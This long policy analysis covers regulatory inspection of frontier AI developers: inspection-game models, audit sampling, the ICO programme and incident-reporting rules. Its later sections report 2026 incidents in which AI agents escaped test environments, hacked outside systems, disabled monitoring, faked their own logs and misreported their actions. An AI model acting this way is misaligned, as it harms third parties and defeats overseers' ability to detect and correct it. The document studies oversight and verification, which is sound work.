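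The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He criticised the older economic account of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 paper and in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. If the chance of punishment is fixed, a higher fine must deter. But Tsebelis argued that the police choose that chance in response to the amount of crime.

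*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rates for two AI systems, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to check the answers. It also penalises the auditor for flagging a correct answer. A regulator faces a similar penalty when it inspects an innocent company, because it may needlessly delay a product and annoy ministers. If the regulator's penalty is *a*, the violation rate becomes (*c* + *a*)/(*L* + *a*). With *a* equal to 20, the rate rises from 20% to 33%, because the regulator needs a stronger suspicion before a visit seems worthwhile.

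On this logic, a legislature that wants fewer violations should change the regulator's incentives. Halving the cost of an inspection to 10 halves the violation rate to 10% and leaves the inspection rate at 30%. Free access to the developer's computing power would help by making inspections cheaper, and any rule that held officials accountable for the violations they missed would also help.

William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook challenged this result in a published exchange with Tsebelis, *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990). They objected that the model's two players meet only once. The objection applies strongly to frontier AI, where the same regulator will face the same companies every year. A developer caught in one year can expect closer attention in the next, and a regulator can build a reputation for inspecting even when it doesn't expect to find anything.

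It is also unclear how the two sides would arrive at the predicted rates. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the equilibrium is generally not stable, so players who adjust gradually may not settle there. A regulator might inspect heavily after a scandal, relax when it finds nothing, and face another scandal a few years later.

Laboratory tests support half of the prediction. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker, 2009) reports two experiments in which people played inspectors and potential offenders. When punishments rose, inspectors inspected less, as the theory predicts, but offenders also offended less, which the theory does not predict. Rauhut and Junker's explanation is that people do not reason through the other side's response as far as the equilibrium requires. A company with a legal department and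 years of dealings with its regulator might reason further than the participants did, so the experiments probably overstate how much a higher fine alone would deter a frontier developer, though I still expect some effect.

### Inspections that miss violations

The model so far assumes that an inspection finds every violation. Real inspectors miss some, especially when a violation happened on an internal system months earlier. If an inspection finds a share *q* of violations, a developer that violates the rules expects to pay *pqF*. The regulator then has to inspect at rate *b*/(*qF*) to keep the developer indifferent between violating and complying, and the violation rate becomes *c*/(*qL*). If inspections find half of all violations, the inspection rate doubles to 60% and the violation rate doubles to 40%.

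A 60% rate across ten developers requires six inspections a year, but the regulator in the earlier example can afford only five. A developer that violates therefore gains 30 and expects to pay 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 25, so all ten developers can expect to profit from violating.

A higher fine helps a regulator in this position. If the penalty doubles to 200, the regulator needs an inspection rate of only 30%, which its budget allows, and the violation rate falls from 100% to 40%. Tsebelis's result therefore holds only where the regulator could inspect more than it does and chooses not to. Because AI regulators have so few qualified staff, they are more likely to be already inspecting as much as they can, and in that case a legislature has good reason to raise fines.

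Only the product of *p* and *q* affects the developer's decision. A regulator can raise that product by making more visits or more thorough ones. Which is cheaper depends on how quickly inspectors stop finding more violations as they spend more days at one company.

### What changes if the regulator commits in advance

In the basic game, the regulator decides each time whether an inspection is worth its cost. Suppose instead that it can commit to inspecting each developer with a probability of 31%, whatever it expects to find. A developer then expects to lose slightly more than it gains by violating, so every developer complies. The regulator spends about 6 per developer (31% of the 20 that each inspection costs) and suffers no losses from violations. Without commitment, it loses 20 per developer to inspections and undetected violations combined.

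The table shows both versions for the cases above, in the same units. The violation rates assume that the regulator doesn't commit to an inspection rate. They fall to zero if it commits to inspecting slightly more often than the rate shown.

| Case | Inspection rate | Violation rate without commitment | Regulator's cost per developer without commitment | Regulator's cost per developer with commitment |
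|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 30% | 20% | 20 | 6 |
| Penalty doubled | 15% | 20% | 20 | 3 |
| Inspection cost halved | 30% | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| Inspections find half of violations | 60% | 40% | 40 | 12 |
| Visiting an innocent firm costs an extra 20 | 30% | 33% | 33 | 12 |

Commitment also restores the value of higher fines. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves, for a more general model, that a regulator with commitment is never worse off when penalties rise or audits become cheaper. If the penalty doubles, the regulator can halve its audit rate. The expected punishment stays the same, so everyone behaves as before, and the regulator spends less on audits.

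The commitment is difficult to keep because a regulator that deters every violation will inspect year after year and find nothing. A finance ministry may then ask why the regulator needs the money, and the regulator itself will be tempted to skip visits. Once developers suspect that it does, the violation rate returns to 20%.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, consider commitment realistic where an institution publishes its audit criteria or a statute requires the check. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act define what the AI Office may do but set no minimum number of inspections. The yearly outside audit in the American FRONTIER Act would come closer to commitment, because the bill fixes the frequency and leaves the developer no choice about it. A regulator without such a statute could publish a yearly inspection rate and have another body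 draw the names of the developers to inspect, so that a skipped visit would at least be visible.

### When the budget is too small to deter anyone

Committing to an audit policy in advance works only if the budget is large enough. Das and colleagues model an office that pays people according to the category they claim to belong to, such as having less than $2,000 in countable assets for Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit. The office can audit only a limited number of claims, and it announces its audit policy before the claimants respond. If several responses are consistent with everyone's self-interest, Das and colleagues assume the one that is worst for the office.

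They find that if the budget is at or below a certain threshold, every possible audit policy has an equilibrium in which everyone claims the highest-paid category. The threshold equals the number of claimants times the extra payment for claiming the top category instead of the one below, divided by the penalty for claiming it falsely.

In one numerical example, claimants receive 1 in the lower category and 2 in the upper, and the penalty for a false claim to the upper category is 4. The threshold is a quarter of the claimants. If there are 1,000 claimants and 250 audits, and everyone claims the upper category, each has a 25% chance of being audited. The expected penalty for lying is 1, which equals the extra payment, so lying costs nothing on average. With slightly more than 250 audits, the office can announce that it will use its whole budget on the upper category if too many people claim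 it. The expected penalty would then exceed the extra payment even if everyone claimed the upper category.

The office needs this capacity mainly as a deterrent. Half of the claimants in the example really belong to the upper category, so if everyone is honest, the office receives 500 such claims, and auditing a quarter of them takes about 125 audits. A budget for 125 audits would look sufficient while claimants were honest, but it could not stop them if they all began to lie, because each false claim would reduce the chance that the others were audited.

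With ten developers and *b*/*F* at 0.3, the corresponding threshold is three inspections a year if inspectors find everything, and six if they find half. The analogy isn't exact, because Das and colleagues assume a very large number of small claimants whom the office can tell apart only by what they claim, whereas an AI regulator knows each developer by name. Suppose the regulator has the budget for two inspections a year, and inspectors find everything. If it chooses among all ten developers, each has a 20% chance of a visit, and all ten violate. If it instead announces that it will draw the two from a named group of six, each of the six faces a 33% chance and complies, while the other four can violate without being inspected. A regulator below the threshold may therefore do better to concentrate its inspections on the developers whose violations would do the most harm than to treat all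 developers equally.

### Random selection and risk scores

The simplest use of random sampling is to estimate how common a problem is. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors question a developer's researchers about work that AI systems largely wrote, to check that somebody understands it. The auditors would have a budget and choose part of their sample at random. If a quarter of all items would fail the audit, a random sample of 17 has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup>) of containing at least one failure.

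A sample of 17 items reliably includes a failure only when failures are common. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance of including one is only 58%, and Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 90 items are needed to reach 99%. Imperfect detection lowers these probabilities further. If auditors recognise only half of the failures they look at, they have a 90% chance of finding at least one among 17 items when a quarter of items fail, and a 35% chance when 5% do.

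Random checks are bad at finding the rarest violations, which are often the ones that matter most. In the earlier example of ten developers making 600 safety claims, three of them false, a random sample of 17 claims has about an 8% chance of including a false one. A regulator would have to check 470 claims to raise that chance to 99%. Random checks can still show that a developer has generally stopped taking care.

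The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but they may cluster, for example because one team ignores a procedure that every other team follows. A sample drawn from across the company can miss that team entirely, which is one reason to take some items from every unit. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing part of the sample this way. To detect rare failures early, they rely on warning signs, such as code that no human reviewed.

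A risk score directs inspectors towards claims that show signs of being false. Suppose eight of 100 claims are false, and a score puts 20 claims in a high-risk group that contains five of the eight. Ten random checks would find 0.8 false claims on average, while ten checks within the high-risk group would find 2.5. If seven checks go to the high-risk group and three to the rest, the average is about 1.9. The three checks outside the group lower the average, but the regulator needs them to learn whether the score still works.

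They also keep developers from moving their violations to where nobody looks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's running example is a loan applicant who can exaggerate income, exaggerate assets or honestly earn a credential. When either lie has a 5% chance of detection, the applicant's cost, including the risk of punishment, is 0.3 for lying about assets, 0.4 for lying about income and 0.6 for earning the credential, so the applicant lies about assets. If the lender raises detection to 40% for both lies, their costs rise to 1.0 and 1.1, and the applicant earns the credential. But if the lender raises it for assets alone, the applicant lies about income instead. A regulator that always tests whether a model refuses to help with weapons, and never inspects internal monitoring, gives a developer a similar reason to save money on monitoring.

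An inspection meant to deter should therefore go where a higher chance of a visit would change a developer's mind, which is not always where the score is highest. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's optimal rule directs the next unit of effort to where the most potential cheaters are close to deciding not to cheat. It leaves alone some cheaters who would take too much effort to deter, so some violations remain even under the best policy. That is easier to accept for loan applications than for the theft of model weights, where one violation could cause the harm the rules exist to prevent.

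They also find that, in their model, welfare is highest with just enough auditing to deter cheating. Auditing beyond that level can make matters worse because audits sometimes accuse honest people. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. A regulator short of inspectors has the same reason as the lender to favour severe penalties and few checks.

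### Rotation

A regulator with five inspections a year could also visit five developers in odd years and the other five in even years. Every developer is then inspected every two years, and none can complain of unfair treatment. However, a developer that knows the schedule can comply in its inspection year and cut corners in the next. Drawing five names at random each year costs the same and gives every developer a 50% chance of inspection every time. But coverage is uneven, and in any four-year period an average of 0.6 of the ten developers would not be visited.

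How much deterrence a regulator loses by inspecting on a predictable rotation depends on whether violations leave traces. A developer can repair a weak access control before the inspectors arrive, but it cannot easily make up for failing to monitor a training run that has already finished. If the logs survive and inspectors may examine past years, a visit in 2028 also deters violations in 2027. The Commission's five-year limit on fines leaves time for such reviews, so rotation in Europe would lose little deterrence against violations that leave traces. The regulator would first need a rule requiring developers to keep the logs.

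Bodkin and colleagues want inspectors to rotate, so that new ones examine the same team from time to time. Inspectors who have worked alongside a team for years may stop asking basic questions. However, a new inspector needs weeks to learn the developer's systems, and under a fixed budget those weeks come out of inspection time.

### Covering nearly everyone: the ICO's eleven developers

With so few companies to supervise, a regulator can consider looking at all of them. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, came close in a two-year programme set up in 2025. It used a risk score to pick 11 priority developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. The score was based on how likely the developers were to be breaking the law, their share of the British market and their use of higher-risk training data. It then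 supervised all 11. The list left out some well-known developers, such as France's Mistral.

The ICO published its results on 8 October 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026). Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's DeepSeek, had changed their practices or promised to. The eleventh, X.AI, had left the programme because the ICO paused its supervision of the company when it opened a formal investigation into the Grok system.

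The programme concentrated on five areas of data-protection law, which the ICO chose partly from information the developers provided, according to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026). The five areas included the legal grounds for using personal data in training and people's rights to see their data and object to its use. The ICO found that some companies had not shown why they needed the data or had described it only vaguely. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* reports that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data.

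Because the ICO looked at nearly every developer, it could see that these weaknesses were common across the industry, which it could not have known from visiting two companies. It could also set out the same expectations for all of them at once. No developer could hope to be skipped or complain that its competitors had been.

The ICO's approach probably sacrificed depth. Its announcement describes engagement, commitments and continued monitoring, but mentions no model tests or office visits. It is also much easier to check whether a company has a written assessment of its legal grounds than whether a model's safeguards hold. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* casts doubt on the value of the promises and in effect raises the question of what happens when a very large company ignores the law. The outcome so far doesn't answer that question, because some of the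 changes are still promises and there is no comparable group of developers that the ICO left alone.

Even with full coverage, the ICO has had to respond to events. It has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent incidents in which AI agents reportedly got round protections and reached outside systems. Three of the four had been in the programme, but its two years of questions were about training data and were not designed to reveal how companies test their agents.

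A safety regulator could combine light checks of every developer with a few deep inspections. Suppose that a 40-day check finds 20% of violations and a further 200-day inspection finds half of what the check missed. With 1,000 days, the regulator could check all ten developers and inspect three of them in depth, chosen at random. A violation would then have a 32% chance of discovery, compared with 25% if the regulator spent everything on five deep inspections. With *b*/*F* at 0.3, only the combination would deter violations. These detection figures are invented, and if the light check found only 10% of violations, the five deep inspections would do better. A regulator would therefore need to measure how much its light checks find before choosing.

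### A few large firms that can see inspectors coming

The models fit frontier AI imperfectly, partly because there are so few firms. In Das and colleagues' model, no single claimant can affect the office's overall workload, but one AI developer out of ten can. If it contests every request and objects to every expert, it uses up days the regulator would otherwise have spent visiting its competitors, so their chance of inspection falls as well. But a regulator with ten firms can learn each one's history and set a separate inspection rate for each, which no benefits office can do for thousands of claimants.

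*F* also depends on firm size. For Alphabet, the EU's maximum fine is more than €9 billion. If a violation gained the company €1 billion and the Commission always imposed the maximum, *b*/*F* would be about 0.11, and a modest inspection rate would deter it. If fines came to a tenth of the maximum, they would be smaller than the gain, and no inspection rate would deter it, even with perfect detection. Nobody knows which case is closer to what the Commission would do, because it has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

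Advance warning is the more serious problem. In the basic game, the developer chooses how to act before it knows whether inspectors will come. In the EU, a developer may learn that an inspection is likely from the steps that usually precede a test, such as the information request and the consultation of the Board, and it can use the time to fix what it can.

When detection is imperfect, the regulator needs an inspection rate of *b*/(*qF*), and warning raises this rate by lowering *q*. With *b*/*F* at 0.3, a regulator whose inspections find half of violations has to inspect 60% of the time. If only a quarter of violations are still present when inspectors arrive, and the inspectors find all of those, the required rate is 120%, so even inspecting every developer every year would not deter violations.

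Bodkin and colleagues propose audits designed to give staff little warning. The auditors prepare without telling the staff responsible, then call a meeting at such short notice that nobody has time to learn what they should already have known. They can do this because they would already be working inside the company, with access to its code and records. An outside regulator must first request that access, which warns the developer. The regulator's best targets are therefore violations that a developer cannot undo in a few weeks, such as an unmonitored training run or a test skipped before release.

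## What reports reach regulators, and how can they be checked?

A regulator has to hear about an unmonitored training run or a skipped test before it can target an inspection at it. The report might come from the developer, an employee, a business customer, an outside expert, a victim or a journalist. Each sees a different part of what happened, and each may have reasons to keep quiet or to exaggerate. The evidence in this section comes from legal texts, a study of whistleblowers in other industries, and the events of 2026, when AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' systems.

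### Developers' own reports

California's SB 53 gives developers 24 hours, rather than 15 days, to report the most urgent incidents. They may report these to whichever authority suits the case, such as the police, so the state's Office of Emergency Services may not be the first to hear about them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review those from the public.

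The duty to report covers few incidents. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights must be reported only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception by a model must be reported only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reports that lawmakers weakened the provision on hacking to cover only physical harm, while New York's bill also covered cases with a potential for serious harm.

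The first large test came in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

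The 15 days run from discovery, which the law does not define. Mondaq advises companies to define it themselves. A company that dates discovery from the end of its internal investigation gets more time than one that dates it from the first alert.

The EU duty is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. But GovAI notes that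 the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after such a report.

A developer can see more about its own models than anyone else can, because it holds the logs. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see most of this, because anyone can run the model on their own machines. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent incident reporting partly for this reason. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that locally run models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

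An honest report can also hurt the company making it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, cited that report when he sued the company, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for candid early reports.

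Competitors may hear about a problem before any authority does. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how members use the agreement are unclear.

California may soon expand its reporting requirements. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, released in November, would widen the list of reportable incidents and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI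 kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The legislature has not yet acted on them.

### Employees

Employees can report things that leave little trace outside the company, such as a warning that managers overruled. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law on frontier models. An engineer who finds a problem outside her own job must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The November recommendations would extend the special protection to contractors and former employees.

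SB 53 places more duties on large developers than on the state for handling employees' reports. A large developer must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. The Attorney General has no deadline for reading an employee's report and does not have to reply.

The EU's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through the tool. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, though this may do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

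Employees may exaggerate because of a grudge, or because they lost an internal argument about safety. They can also be honest but mistaken. Someone who knows that one monitoring system was off may not know that another team was running a second one.

### Thirty whistleblowers

No comparable data exist on AI whistleblowers, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields for each case, including the whistleblower's position, motives and treatment.

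At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Employers clearly retaliated against 17 of the 30 (57%) and may have retaliated against three more (67% in total), for whom information is incomplete. Four people received death threats. At least 87% appeared to have moral motives. Money was part of the motive in 27% of cases, although rewards were rarely available.

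Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last report to someone outside it. So by the time a regulator hears from an employee, the company may have an earlier complaint on file. An inspector can ask for that complaint and the company's reply, which would show what managers knew and when.

Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously. Beri and Baker attribute the low figure to their sample, since named whistleblowers make better news stories and are more likely to end up on a list. The figure therefore doesn't show that AI employees have little use for anonymity. In a small safety team, a detailed report may identify its writer even without a name.

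The lists also include only people whose reports succeeded, leaving out employees who kept quiet, weren't believed, or were wrong. A regulator therefore can't use the study to estimate how often violations lead to reports or how often reports are false. The study is better evidence of the harm people suffer for reporting, although some of these cases may be famous because of the retaliation.

### Business customers and the scientific panel

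Companies that build products on someone else's model have the right to complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the AI Act. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions concerned and why the company suspects a breach. These companies use the model regularly, so they can notice missing documentation or a safeguard that stopped working after an update. They can't see how the developer trained the model or who has access to its weights.

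Companies that build products on a model depend on its developer. A start-up whose only product runs on one model may decide that a complaint isn't worth the risk to the relationship. Another company may complain to gain leverage in a dispute over prices, especially if the developer also competes with it. Article 89 sets no deadline for answering complaints, so the AI Office can deal with them when it has time.

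Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert should be less likely than an ordinary tip to be a false alarm, because experts must give their reasons for it. It may also come later, since the panel has to get information and agree on what it means. After informing the Board, the AI Office can use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to.

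### Researchers, victims and journalists

Outside researchers can show that a model does something dangerous, but they usually can't show whether the developer already knew. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that an API was the most common way to release the models that Stanford University's yearly AI Index tracked in 2025. It also reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

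Some of the 2026 breakouts became public only after independent researchers discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. But researchers who need a developer's permission to test its models have a reason to avoid antagonizing it. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep on good terms with developers, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Researchers without such ties may instead have an incentive to report alarming results, which attract more attention than reassuring ones.

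Victims can see which of their files an intruder opened and when, but they may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose it was. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that OpenAI agents had sent millions of requests to its services and may have contributed to a partial outage in May, according to the commentary newsletter *Profitable Panic*. Such traffic can look to an administrator like that of any other disruptive bot. GovAI therefore recommends rules that would make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. A victim may also keep a breach quiet to avoid alarming its customers, or overstate the damage if it hopes for compensation.

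Journalists can combine leaks, court papers and victims' accounts. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents in September 2026 to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before. But headlines can also be wrong about who was at fault. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

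California's office may ignore any information it receives from researchers, victims and journalists. The European AI Office can act on such information under the powers described earlier, but if the information concerns a model, it will normally have to start by asking the developer.

### How many reports arrive

No AI regulator appears to have published a count of the reports it receives. The first official figures should come from California, where the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each publish yearly summaries from January 2027. The office's summary will cover only incidents it has reviewed, so any messages from the public that it leaves unread will not appear. Developers could also file almost no reports for 2026, because the reporting threshold is so high.

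Public databases give a rough idea of how many reports a regulator might receive. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security. A separate OECD count reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026, up from an average of more than 300 over the preceding months. These databases include all kinds of AI, so only a small share of the entries would concern a frontier regulator. They also rely heavily on news coverage, so their totals rise when journalists become more interested in AI, even if systems fail no more often.

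The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the number of senders. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. California's law uses a narrower definition that excludes most of them. A regulator that receives almost no reports under the narrower definition may receive more than it can read under the wider one.

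### Would developers' reports have been enough in 2026?

The table shows five cases from 2026 and how long it took for an authority or the public to hear about each.

| Incident | Date of event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When an authority or the public heard | Lag from the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, though it had detected irregular activity in May | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI |
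| OpenAI agent opens non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Early July at the latest | Apparently OpenAI | Not public | By September | 84 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Apparently Anthropic | By 30 July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Not public | Not public | Early September, from Reuters | More than 3 months |
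| Anthropic model sends a false tip to a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia | July | Anthropic | 28 September | 7 October | 68–98 days |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and the dates of the Anthropic breaches come from Anadolu Agency's coverage of the company's disclosure. The Australian and Philadelphia figures come from the newsletter *Profitable Panic*, a less reliable source, which gives no start date for the 84 days. If they began with the event, it happened by early July, because Wang and colleagues date the Australian government's investigation to September.

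California would probably not have learned of any of these cases from the reports its law requires of developers. The state said the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold, and Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the German website or the breaches by Anthropic's models either. A false tip that ended up in a spam filter fits the legal definition even less.

A lower threshold would have produced reports, but they would have been late. Anthropic took between 59 and 89 days to find the Philadelphia tip and another nine to tell the police. Those nine days would have met a 15-day deadline, and a 48-hour deadline would have saved only a week. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack one day after tracing it to its own agents. In both cases most of the delay came before the developer knew what had happened, so a reporting deadline would not have shortened it.

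Reports from outsiders would not have been enough either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it, but the Anthropic cases seem to have been discovered because the company reviewed its own records. An internal review at OpenAI also found that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Matias and Zhang write that developers quickly identified similar incidents after the Hugging Face attack became known. At least some of the evidence was probably already in logs that nobody had searched.

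This suggests that a duty to search the logs regularly would do more than a shorter deadline. However, five cases are weak evidence for a rule, and the table includes only disclosed incidents. Incidents that nobody has found yet may have longer lags than any of these.

### From a first reading to the logs

The easiest check is whether the sender could have observed what the report describes. A customer who claims that somebody stole a model's weights is probably guessing, but if a customer attaches the model's answers, the regulator has something to test. On California's form, the sender gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public may find it hard to give those reasons, because they have to apply a legal definition to something they can only partly see from outside.

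Next, the regulator can trace the report to its most direct source. Wang and colleagues did this for 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents, using AI models to compare each one with a company's own account, a security advisory or a victim's statement. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Two contradicted their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. Nearly a third contained a mistake, but very few were wrong about the incident as a whole. Private tips may be less accurate, since a company or a researcher had already examined many of these public reports.

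Corroboration requires a second source that does not depend on the first. Several news outlets reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had been involved in at least 80 incidents, but they all took the number from the California Attorney General's office. The office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If so, the articles all rest on the company's own count and do not corroborate each other.

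The regulator can then demand documents, but the company initially decides what to hand over. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it 47 days later. In his complaint, he says the company had answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested either account. A company will find it harder to respond with blog posts if the regulator requests a named log from one day instead of everything about an incident.

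Logs are better evidence than a company's summary, but an agent may have tampered with them. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Inspectors should look for records that the agent could not change, such as those on the victim's servers, and check whether the times match. This works only if the records still exist, and GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep.

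A log also has to include failed attempts, because an inspector who sees only escapes can't tell whether the main problem is the model or the barrier that contains it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) splits the chance that an agent escapes at a given step into two factors, *e* = *ab*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its permitted area and *b* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose one agent tries at half of its steps, behind a barrier that fails 2% of the time, and another tries at 2% of its steps, behind a barrier that fails half the time. Both escape at 1% of steps, but the main problem is the model in the first case and the barrier in the second.

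Bouke audited 22 published incidents and found that in 20 of them the environment had allowed the agent to act outside its limits. Such a high share is partly to be expected, because blocked attempts rarely become published incidents.

Interviews can fill gaps in the records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe interviews as relatively simple to set up and suggest that inconsistencies between staff members' accounts may reveal a violation. The method fails if everyone involved lies well. Baker and colleagues also discuss rerunning part of a training run to check whether the results match the developer's records, but they warn that a developer might design code or data to fool the test.

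### Testing a report as a causal claim

An inspector can also try to reproduce the incident. Wang and colleagues' method, ROGUE-AI, does this without access to the developer. It treats a report as the claim that a particular hazard caused an agent to do harm, and tests that claim by running agents with and without the hazard.

In their main example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues built an offline copy of this setup in which running the software's tests would wipe the live data. They also built a control that was identical except that the tests used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

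In symbols, if *h* is the harm and *H* the hazard, the method estimates

*τ* = P(*h* | do(*H*)) − P(*h* | do(not *H*)).

The "do" means the experimenter adds or removes the hazard, instead of comparing cases where it happened to be present or absent. If *τ* is above zero for a model, the hazard makes that model more likely to cause the harm.

For the comparison to be fair, the harm must be possible in the copy with the hazard and impossible in the copy without it, and the two copies must be otherwise identical. Wang and colleagues check the first two conditions by telling a model to behave recklessly in both copies. To keep the test close to the original incident, an agent doing the task normally must run into the hazard, and the builders may not add any pressure or hint that the report does not mention. At the end of each session, a program inspects the files or database instead of relying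 on the agent's account, because agents misreport what they did.

AI models used the 253 reports to build 108 replications of 96 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28 per replication. The reported harm occurred at least once in 89% of the replications. Agents using five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

In a trial, the quality review process rejected all eight faulty builds, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. A failed replication is weak evidence against a report. If no harm occurs in 15 sessions, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%, and after 30 harmless sessions it could still be 11%.

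Wang and colleagues also recreated the Australian Medicare incident. The five models entered the restricted part of the portal in 14 of 15 sessions when the browser had a saved sign-in, and in none of the 30 control sessions. In this reconstruction, at least, a saved sign-in was enough to lead current models into a restricted area. But OpenAI's agent ran on an experimental model, and Wang and colleagues could not see the company's logs, so they can't establish that the agent got in the same way. They also can't establish when OpenAI noticed, which matters more for a reporting duty than how the agent got in.

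A false report can also pass the replication test. If someone invented a story about an agent deleting a shared database, the replication would probably succeed, because agents do make that mistake. A successful replication shows only that the incident could have happened as described.

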